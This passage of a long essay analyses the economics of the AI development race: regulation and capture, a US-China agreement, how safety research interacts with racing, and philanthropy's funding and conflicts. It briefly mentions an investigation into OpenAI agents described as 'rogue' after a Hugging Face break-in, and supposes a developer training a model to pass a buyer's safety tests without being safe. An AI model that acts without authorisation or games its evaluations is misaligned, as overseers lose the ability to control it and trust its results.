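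Gan's model cannot settle whether the companies want to save money, because research in the model costs no money. It shows that selfish developers would welcome a common rule that kept them alive, so Anthropic could benefit from one without having invented the danger. DuPont also expected to profit from the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

Whether the charge about small companies holds depends on how the rule is written. Amodei's proposal covers only developers at or near the frontier, and New York's law applies to developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue. A limit on the most capable models would also give followers time to catch up. But a size threshold doesn't rule out a cartel among the firms above it. The American Conservative gives an example from the 1930s, when the head of General Electric proposed trade associations to keep prices high and exempted firms with fewer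 than 50 employees.

The details of a limit would show whom it served. A rule meant for safety would let any newcomer build what the leaders already sell, under the same safety conditions, and would leave prices and sales of existing models alone. A rule that limited the number of licensed developers, or let the leaders decide who met the standard, would protect the leaders whether or not it made AI safer. Gan likewise distinguishes standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but warns that an antitrust exemption might still do harm.

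Even an honest rule could hurt customers, because better models would arrive later. Existing models might become cheaper as developers moved computers from research to serving customers, but Gan's model does not include prices, so it cannot test this.

### Why governments may fail too

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In answer, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century earlier in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that an industry generally acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. The free-rider problem helps explain it, since a rule may be worth billions to a few companies but only a few dollars to each member of the public, who therefore has little reason to study it.

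Regulatory capture can make a rule too weak as well as too hard on newcomers. AI companies supply much of the evidence about their own models, as the lead industry once did about lead, and they can hire away the officials who understand that evidence. Public evaluators with good pay and their own access to the models would make regulators less dependent on the companies, but their work is a public good that legislators may not want to fund.

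Even honest officials may not know where to set a limit. On Jones's figures, a year's delay in a technology that could halve the death rate is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. An official who couldn't tell whether the delay would lower the risk by 0.1 points or by 2 wouldn't know whether it was worthwhile. Officials also had yet to define "super intelligence" on the day of the Accord, when Trump ordered the government to propose a definition within 60 days.

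That uncertainty is an argument for rules that officials can adjust, such as a waiting period that an agency can extend. But the agency may extend the wait too readily, because voters can see an accident it allowed but not a cure it delayed.

The greatest obstacle may be that governments want to win. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, after Amodei's first essay, Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A government with that aim treats its own developers' speed as a benefit and doesn't consider itself responsible for the danger to other countries. It may still punish carelessness that embarrasses it at home, but an American government with that aim would see a rule that slowed every American company as giving China an advantage.

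### An agreement with China

Chinese state media were just as hostile. Romero quotes the *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This view had some basis, because Amodei wanted to slow American companies while tightening controls on the chips China can buy.

The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four outcomes, called "Subversion", the leading country pauses and the one behind races to catch up. Export controls are meant to prevent this by slowing the follower. But in the model, the follower stops racing when it believes a catastrophe would harm it more, and a shortage of chips doesn't change that belief. Evidence that frightened both governments could therefore do more for an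 agreement than another restriction on chips, though the controls might still gain time if they worked.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with another exchange due by November. Neither limits AI development, but a report of a serious accident could persuade the other government that the danger was real, unless it dismissed the report as a trick to slow its AI development.

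Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. The first is the easiest to accept, because neither country gives up much by banning a weapon it fears in the hands of terrorists. The higher levels require each side to know what the other is doing. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has also suggested a global mechanism, loosely based on missile treaties, for slowing or pausing AI. Anthropic said the leading developers would have to show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he doubted that Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

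Past arms treaties focused on what countries could verify. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect. Later treaties limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Satellites could not verify a limit on how quickly an AI system improves its successor.

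Governments could start by limiting things they can count, such as advanced chips and the large data centres that house them. This would slow AI development if no country could hide many chips, but it would also restrict medical research and ordinary services. The limit would become less effective as developers learned to train better models with the same hardware. To limit only dangerous research, each country would have to let foreign inspectors see how its developers use their computers, without letting the inspectors copy the research.

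## Does better safety technology make a race safer?

If nobody can slow a race down, better safety methods might make it less dangerous at the same speed. Developers have too little reason to pay for them, because the results also help their rivals and the public.

Suppose that five developers, each worth $500bn, each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $50tn catastrophe. For $2bn, any one of them could find a method that halved the risk at all five. That developer would save only $1.25bn in expected losses, so it would not do the research. The five together would save $6.25bn and the world $125bn. If the research cost $1bn, a single developer would gain from doing it, but each would still prefer that another did it.

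A developer that has found a safety method loses little by sharing it, because a catastrophe at a rival would ruin the developer too. If the method also improves the product, the developer can earn back the cost of the research, but has a reason to keep the results secret.

Free riding also affects how carefully developers use the methods they have. The draft paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) considers races in which the loser's system can also cause a disaster. These races become more dangerous as more of the total risk depends on the loser, because competitors who are behind take less care and each competitor can rely on the others' safety work.

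### Safer cars and riskier driving

More safety research may not reduce risk, because people may use a technology less carefully once it is safer. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, or risk compensation, and the best-known claim about it concerns cars. American rules of 1966 required seat belts and other safety devices, and engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. He concluded that drivers who felt safer took more risks, so the devices saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016), he recalled that he had asked his research assistant to estimate the benefit of the rules, and the assistant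 could not find any.

Other researchers soon challenged this. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for predictions. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the direct benefit of the safety devices was much larger.

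Seat-belt laws provided a better test, because American states introduced them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant sign of riskier driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise in most versions of the analysis, but they did in some that gave more weight to larger states.

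Much other road safety research cannot answer this question because it relies on police reports. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that these reports cover only crashes that happened, so they leave out drivers who avoided one. The state-wide totals in the seat-belt studies do not have this problem.

Offsetting may be stronger among people who are competing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, the safety changes left the number of driver casualties about the same on average. This is one study of a small group, but the difference makes sense because driving faster may win a racing driver the championship, while it saves a commuter only a few minutes.

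### What competitors do with a safety breakthrough

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three colleagues in which companies racing to develop AI trade safety against performance. A breakthrough in safety lets a company build the same system with less risk, or a more powerful system with the same risk. Competition can push companies to choose so much extra power that the breakthrough does not reduce risk. But if they are already building the most powerful systems they can, they cannot use the breakthrough to build more powerful ones, so it makes everyone safer.

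A small change to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the same pattern. In their example with five teams that know nobody's capability, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the winner's AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Now suppose that somebody gives all the teams a better safety method:

| New method | Safety each team still gives up performance for | Chance of disaster |
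|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 60% |
| Adds 0.3 to safety at no cost | 0.1 | 60% |
| Adds 0.7 to safety at no cost | 0 | 30% |
| Halves the performance lost for each unit of safety | 0.8 | 20% |

When the method adds 0.3, every team cuts its own precautions by 0.3, because a total safety level of 0.4 is still the point at which a better chance of winning is just worth the extra danger. When the method adds 0.7, teams run out of precautions to cut, so total safety rises, though by less than 0.7. With the last method, cutting a unit of safety gains a team only half as much performance, so teams have less reason to do it. Research that reduces the performance teams give up for additional precautions may therefore do more good in a race than research that gives everyone a fixed amount of extra safety.

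A safer method can raise the total risk if competitors were holding back only because of the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another draft paper, models two states racing for a military technology, one of them ahead. Each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or wait until it knows more. The leader can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The table applies the paper's formulas to a safety improvement that reduces the chance of disaster from 22% to 16% each time a state deploys its most powerful version. It assumes that the states settle on the safest outcome open to them.

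| How bad it is to lose the race | Total risk before the improvement | Total risk after it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% as bad as a disaster | 4% | 17% |
| 60% as bad as a disaster | 24% | 17% |

In the first row, a 22% risk makes both states wait. At 16% they both deploy immediately, so the safer technology makes a disaster four times as likely. In the second row, the states are so afraid of losing that they deploy at either level of risk, and the improvement makes a disaster less likely. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when the rivals are still fairly cautious.

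Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk very unlikely in practice, because its model produces one only under restrictive assumptions. The jump in the table is also exaggerated in part by the small number of versions the states can choose from. But a milder form of the problem is plausible. If GPT-6.1 Astra were partially fixed, for example, OpenAI might release the shelved model while some of the danger remained.

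### How much of the gain do developers give back?

Gan put numbers on this response for three racing developers. If safety research became more productive, the danger at any given speed would fall, but the developers would also devote more of their computing to capability research:

| Productivity of safety research | Computing used for capability research | Risk if speed did not change | Risk after developers respond | Share of the gain given back |
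|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

Developers speed up because, with less danger left, a month's delay removes less of it. Their extra speed cancels a smaller share of the safety gain in the last row than in the row above because they have already reached the model's 95% speed limit.

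Better safety research can instead make developers more willing to wait. If it were only three-quarters as productive as in the baseline, they would also race at the 95% limit, because waiting would achieve too little, and the risk would be 89%. In this model, developers are most willing to wait when safety research works well enough to make a delay useful and a lot of danger remains.

Requiring every developer to do more safety research has a similar result. When Gan doubled the share of computing used for safety to 10%, the risk fell to 67.5%. The rise to 25% considered earlier for the White House Accord cut the risk to 54%. The formulas imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if the developers had not sped up, so their speeding up cancelled roughly a quarter of the reduction.

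When a quarter of their computing is reserved for safety, the developers use the rest for capability research and leave none for customers. They can do this because sales during the race bring them no income in the model. Real companies need income from sales, so they would probably speed up less.

Safety research therefore still helps in this race, but it is no substitute for a slower pace. Even if the research became twice as productive, the racing developers would face a 44% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would reduce the risk to 6% without that improvement.

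### Research that improves both safety and capability

Safety research can affect the speed of development by changing what developers choose to do, but some of it also speeds up development directly. For example, training language models on people's ratings of their answers made the models less likely to give harmful replies, but also made them much more useful products.

Gan considers two scenarios, in which development at full speed carries a 75% or a 25% chance of catastrophe. In both, the cumulative hazard rises by about 6% if the technology arrives a month earlier. A safety finding that removed a tenth of the hazard would therefore have no net benefit if it also brought development forward by about seven weeks. Funders should ask how much a project might speed up development as well as how much safer it would make the result.

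This overlap also makes promises about safety research hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, over four years. The following year, a group led by Yoshua Bengio asked developers to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell whether the training is for safety or capability. A company that had to meet a quota could relabel work it wanted to do anyway as safety research.

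Extra safety research also needs computing power, which can be taken from customers or from capability research. Gan compares these two options for a single developer under a regulator. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the dangerous period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous scenario, without delaying any new capability. This assumes the developer does much of the extra research early, when its results can protect every later model.

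If the developer instead takes computing from capability research, safety researchers get more time, but customers wait longer for better models. The developer gives up less this way if it already uses most of its computing for research, or if customers could not use the computing that becomes free once development is finished. The calculation assumes a single developer, so it leaves out rivals, who might speed up in response.

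### Developing the protection first

The risk also depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for governments and other funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022).

Suppose a new laboratory method creates a 0.5% yearly chance of an engineered pandemic, and a vaccine that would prevent one is ten years away. The total risk over those ten years is 4.9%. Either developing the vaccine five years sooner or delaying the method by five years would cut this to 2.5%.

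Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, such as DNA synthesis machines with built-in screening, from those that defend people against its effects, such as vaccines, and those that replace it, such as the substitutes for CFCs. Defences such as monitoring waste water for new pathogens have a further advantage in a race, because they give no competitor a better chance of winning.

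The principle requires people to predict which technologies will be dangerous, but the same knowledge can often be used to protect or to harm. Studying how a virus spreads may help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. A protective technology also does nothing until people use it. DuPont, for example, had substitutes for CFCs but shelved them.

### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

Funders can pay for protective technology before or after it exists. A grant pays for the work whether or not it succeeds, which suits early research, but the funder has to choose the right team. A prize pays only for success, so the funder only has to define success. But if a project costs $10m and has a one in five chance of succeeding, the prize must be at least $50m to attract anyone.

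Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that subsidising the most careful developer often helps only if that developer is much more careful than its rivals. If it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy can make a disaster more likely. This is possibly because the race becomes closer, so the rivals cut corners to keep up.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price if somebody makes it. It addresses a fear among vaccine makers that once they have paid for research and factories, governments will bargain the price down until it barely covers the cost of production.

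The best-known case is the vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5bn to help supply it to poor countries. Manufacturers that agreed to supply the vaccine for ten years would receive $7 a dose at first and no more than $3.50 later. Each manufacturer's share of the $1.5bn depended on how much of the annual target of 200 million doses it agreed to supply.

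GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, which entitled each of them to $225m. That was enough to add $3.50 to the price of the first 64 million of each company's 300 million doses. Each company could earn an average of $4.25 a dose over the whole contract.

Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). By then, more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The fund comes to about $2,100 per life saved, but this excludes the vaccine's basic price, and some of those children would have received it without the commitment.

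People disagree about how much the commitment itself achieved. Both companies' vaccines were already finished or in the last stages of development in 2009, so the money cannot have caused their invention. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the money went to companies already making billions from the vaccine in rich countries. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only about ten years after the commitment began, and it had also received grants.

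The commitment may have done more to persuade companies to build factories. Kremer and his co-authors point out that the pneumococcal vaccine spread through poor countries several years faster than a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. This suggests that the commitment helped, but the two vaccines could have spread at different speeds for other reasons. Kremer was also not a neutral judge, because he had helped develop the idea of advance market commitments.

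Advance market commitments should work best for protection that a buyer can specify and test, such as a comfortable mask that filters out nearly all airborne viruses. A safe AI system is much harder to specify, and a developer might train a model to pass the buyer's tests without making it safe. Governments could more easily write a narrower commitment, such as a promise to buy a device that lets foreign inspectors check how a data centre uses its chips without letting them copy the research.

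## What can philanthropy do about the gap, and what can it not do?

Foundations and rich individuals can pay for protection that no company would find profitable to provide, as the Gates Foundation did when it helped buy pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. But reducing a shared risk is a public good, so donors too have a reason to let others pay for it.

### Donors free ride too

*On the private provision of public goods* (1986), by the economists Ted Bergstrom, Larry Blume and Hal Varian, models people who divide their wealth between their own consumption and gifts to a public good, each treating the others' gifts as fixed.

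Suppose two donors have $100m each, and each donor's well-being equals what she keeps multiplied by the total that both spend on preventing a catastrophe. Each does best by giving until what she keeps equals that total, so each gives $33m, for a total of $67m. Both would be better off if each gave $50m. With ten such donors, the total would be only $91m, although the group would do best with $500m.

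Gifts can also displace other gifts. If a foundation adds $30m of new money, the original two donors cut their giving by $20m between them, and the total rises by only $10m. If a government instead taxes the two donors $10m each and spends the money on the same cause, they cut their gifts by $20m and the total does not change.

Moving wealth between the donors may also leave total giving unchanged. If one has $80m and the other $120m, the poorer donor gives $20m less than before and the richer one $20m more. But if one has $50m and the other $150m, the poorer donor stops giving and the total rises to $75m. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (2007), a tribute to the 1986 paper, lists among its surprises that making incomes more equal may reduce the supply of a public good.

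Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in a model of private giving, the share of people who give falls towards zero as the economy grows. According to a review by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, only the richest person gives when there are many potential donors. Andreoni considered this a failure of the model, because a great many people actually give to charity. They may want to look generous, or they may enjoy giving, which economists call a "warm glow". Spending on catastrophic risk looks more like the model, since a few very rich people provide much of the money, but this may simply be because few other people had heard of the problem until recently.

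Economists have tested for displacement mainly by checking whether private gifts fall when a government gives a charity a grant. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) describes a study of more than 8,000 American charities in which private gifts fell by about three-quarters of the grant. But 70% of that fall occurred because the charities did less fundraising after receiving the grant. In Canada, people who gave directly increased their gifts, possibly because they took the grant as a sign of quality. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes from a wider range of studies that displacement is usually small or incomplete.

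A large gift can also attract others when a project is useless until it is fully funded, because donors won't give if they don't expect the rest of the money to arrive. Fundraisers for new buildings therefore often collect about 30% of the cost from a few large donors before announcing the campaign.

### Acting before voters or customers ask

The largest funder of work on AI risk is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority of voters and no paying customers (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He also said donors can fund public goods "before the government is ready to regulate",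 and that regulators can later hire the experts donors have trained.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in fits this description. OpenAI brought in two non-profits: METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood had received a grant of about $36.6m from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger said this infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He said governments' own AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

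Donors can also influence companies' rules. METR developed an early version of the idea that companies should strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and it reports that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. This influence is limited because companies can rewrite voluntary policies, as Anthropic and OpenAI did under competitive pressure.

Donors can also pay for advocacy, which companies seldom fund when its success would cost them money. A group that campaigns for a limit on AI development has nothing to sell, and even people who agree with it can leave others to fund it.

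### Did the money make a difference?

Donors often claim credit for changes that would have happened anyway. Judging a grant means asking what would have happened without it. Some of the best-documented cases involve nuclear weapons.

As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, was paying for research at Harvard on what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons. Ashton Carter, who later became US Secretary of Defense, led the study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. In November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Days later the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400m helping to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme deactivated more than 7,600 warheads and helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the weapons on their territory.

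Carnegie cannot take all the credit. Nunn had already proposed a larger aid package with a colleague in the House of Representatives and dropped it because of opposition. The failed Soviet coup that August had also made the danger obvious. The research probably helped Nunn and Lugar persuade other senators and design the programme, and Carter soon helped to run it. Even a small effect could have justified the cost. If research costing $1m raised the chance of a $400m programme by five percentage points, each dollar of research would have brought an average of $20 in public spending.

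The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn founded with the media owner Ted Turner, had a clearer effect, though its benefit is less certain. In 2006 it offered the International Atomic Energy Agency $50m, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, for a reserve of reactor fuel. Countries that could count on the reserve would have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. The offer depended on governments contributing another $100m, which they had promised by 2009. The fuel arrived at a storage site in Kazakhstan in 2019.

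Governments had discussed such a reserve for decades without creating one, so this one very likely exists because of the gift. The condition made free riding harder, because a government that refused to contribute risked losing the $50m. But it is hard to name a country that gave up enriching uranium because of the reserve, and Iran kept enriching it. The reserve may still be worthwhile as insurance, even if no country ever draws on it.

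The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear work is a test in the other direction. The foundation was the largest private funder of work on nuclear risks, providing between a third and a half of all foundation funding in the field. In 2021 it announced it would leave by the end of 2023, after an evaluation found no clear path to its goal of ending the production of material for nuclear bombs. In the simple model, other donors would have replaced much of the money. Some gave more, and the adviser Longview Philanthropy set up a fund for nuclear policy, but by outside estimates foundation spending in the field still fell by roughly a third.

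Research groups lost staff just as Russia's invasion of Ukraine made nuclear war a greater worry. Nobody can show that the lost grants would have made the world safer, since relations between the nuclear powers were getting worse for much larger reasons. But the episode shows how fragile a field is when it depends on one donor, whose trustees may change their minds.

The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and few natural predators could eat them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They asked laboratories not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed the bacteria would be safe. Some of these scientists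 had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. Open Philanthropy had supported the work behind the warning.

In 2025 scientists met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to discuss limits on mirror bacteria research, and a UNESCO committee on bioethics recommended a worldwide moratorium, which is not binding. The scientists had estimated that building mirror bacteria would take at least a decade, so we cannot yet say that their warning prevented anything. The warning was also easy to follow, because no company was selling a product that depended on mirror bacteria. But a private donor had paid for people to examine the danger before anyone had a financial interest in ignoring it, which did not happen with leaded petrol.

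### How much are donors spending?

There is no complete count of spending on catastrophic risk, and the main funders count different things. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training and support of people in the field. The organisation expected to commit more than $1bn in 2026, and it committed $352m in August 2026 alone. For comparison, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) counted $196m in all Open Philanthropy grants on AI risks up to December 2021.

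The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, promised in March 2026 to give at least $1bn over the following year. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the money will also pay for disease research and community programmes. In October 2026 the Foundation announced $50m for 163 local non-profits, including arts and journalism groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Those grants may do good, but they are not meant to prevent a catastrophe.

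Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes a smaller pool, the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute created.

| Funder | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | Over $1bn expected in 2026 | Commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Over $150m so far in 2026 | Grants on biological risks |
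| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1bn in the year from March 2026 | Grants for all purposes |
| Alignment Project | Over £27m in total | Research on making AI systems do what people intend, including $7.5m from OpenAI |

Coefficient's two programmes should therefore exceed $1.15bn in 2026. Total spending is higher, because this figure leaves out other donors, governments, work on nuclear risks and AI companies' own safety spending. But Berger said in early September that Coefficient would give away $2bn in 2026 for all causes, and TNW reports that about half would go to global health. That would leave about $1bn for AI, biosecurity, animal welfare and everything else, which is less than the $1.15bn expected for the two programmes. Coefficient may have raised its plans, or the AI commitments may include money it will pay in later years.

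Coefficient's AI commitments come to about $1 for every $1,100 that the five largest American technology companies invested in 2025 ($380bn in total), and $1 for every $760 they are expected to invest in 2026. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's entire $1bn would bring the 2026 ratio to $1 for every $380. Matching the companies' investment dollar for dollar would not be a sensible target, because much of it goes to data centres that also run ordinary software, and safety research doesn't need as many chips as a frontier model.

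Donations could soon grow much larger. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370bn to give away once both companies had gone public. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $37bn annually, close to the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package of measures against catastrophes. But much of the money would probably go to health and other causes.

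Even that sum could not pay developers to slow down. It is less than the $55bn that one month's delay would cost a single developer in Gan's main example, and the other developers would still be racing. Donors can achieve much more by funding research and advocacy that might lead to a common rule, as Carnegie's research contributed to a government programme.

### The non-profit that joined the race

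OpenAI is an awkward case for philanthropists who worry about AI. Donors, including Elon Musk, funded it as a non-profit research laboratory from 2015. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30m grant, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, hoping to make its work safer. He stayed until 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 to attract investors. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the non-profit's expenses fell from $51m in 2018 to $3.3m in 2019. Several senior OpenAI staff later left to found Anthropic, so two of the leading competitors grew out of a laboratory that donors had created to benefit the public.

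In Gan's main example, donors who create a third developer raise the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. Creating it would be worthwhile only if it were extraordinarily careful or led its rivals to be.

The donors' supporters can reply that Google was already investing heavily in AI and that commercial investors would have funded a rival sooner or later. The donations were tiny compared with what investors later provided. On this view, donors made the race start sooner but did not cause it. That is plausible, but an earlier start leaves less time for safety research, and a donor who expects others to build the technology anyway is using the same argument as the developers.

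Under an agreement with regulators in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's board still controls the company, and the Foundation received a 26% stake then worth about $130bn. It can spend that money on public goods that the company would not provide. But a rule that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation $13bn, 13 times what it promised to give away in a year. Its board therefore has a charitable as well as a commercial reason to oppose such a rule. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by WTOP News, said people should ask whether the company's product serves humanity as well as where the profits go.

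### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates that his stake was worth $3bn to $9bn at the company's January 2026 valuation. The range is wide because little about the stake is public. The site also reports that he moved $500m of the stake into a non-profit vehicle in November 2025.

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, though the pledge is not legally enforceable. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions* estimates this would be about $5.4bn each at a valuation of $380bn, leaving each founder roughly $1.4bn. If a law halved the company's value, a founder would lose $0.7bn personally and have $2.7bn less to give away. The pledge removes most of the selfish reason to oppose the law, but a founder who believes her donations will save many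 lives may still want to protect the company's value.

These interests could influence which groups receive money. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal is weak evidence of such influence, since Coefficient may have thought that other groups would achieve more. But a donor with no shares in AI would be better placed to make that judgement. Coefficient's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, and that these ties can create conflicts.

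Money from AI shares is also likely to run short at a bad time. TNW points out that if AI companies lost value, the budget for checking them would shrink. Donors could reduce this risk by selling shares early and investing in something else. If they don't, charities can lose grants they have counted on, as happened in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder supported work on existential risk, collapsed. FTX's $500m investment in Anthropic sold for $884m in 2024, but the money went to repay the exchange's customers.

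### Are the evaluators independent?

The American Conservative claims that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. It treats this as a tie to Anthropic because Karnofsky now works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

METR's list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, which gathers money from several donors, as well as foundations and pooled funds. The list doesn't name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so it doesn't settle whether they fund METR. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Its rule on employee donations used to be less strict. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's head, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding.

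A personal tie did exist. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* describes him as a former unpaid adviser and discloses that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. The charge about funding applies more clearly to Redwood, because Coefficient is one of its major donors. In the Hugging Face case, however, Redwood was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so any bias towards Anthropic from its funding would have given it a reason to be too harsh, not too lenient.

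Evaluators' reliance on AI companies for access may be a more serious problem than their reliance on donations. AI companies give METR free use of their models, and OpenAI decided whom to invite to investigate its agents. An evaluator who embarrasses a company may not be invited back. Even a generous and independent donor cannot solve this, because only a law can force a company to give evaluators access.

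Donations from many people without shares in AI would leave evaluators more independent than fees from AI companies or money from governments that want their own developers to win. But such donations are the hardest to collect, because each person can free ride on the others. Rules on gifts vary between groups. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient, found in March 2026 that Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepted money from large AI companies, while several other safety groups had published no policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

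### Who chooses which risks matter?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that a few rich people have too much influence over research on existential risk, whether or not those people own shares in AI companies. They describe the field as elitist, with most of its researchers in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and much of its money coming from billionaires.

Cremer and Kemp argue that this affects what researchers count as a danger. Much of the field relies on what they call the "techno-utopian approach", in which the worst outcome is losing a vast, technologically advanced future. In a strict version, even another billion years of people living well and fairly on Earth would count as an existential catastrophe if technology stopped advancing. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree with this. Someone who did agree would naturally prefer research on making advanced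 AI safe to a decision not to build it. They criticise Ord's book *The Precipice* for showing this preference, because it treats AI as the largest risk but recommends research instead of delay or democratic control.

One reply, suggested by Berger's defence of philanthropy, is that private donors can pay to protect future people and foreigners, who have no vote. Shulman and Thornley's calculation also shows that people can support much more spending on prevention without believing in a vast future. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that people with very different values can agree that extinction would be bad.

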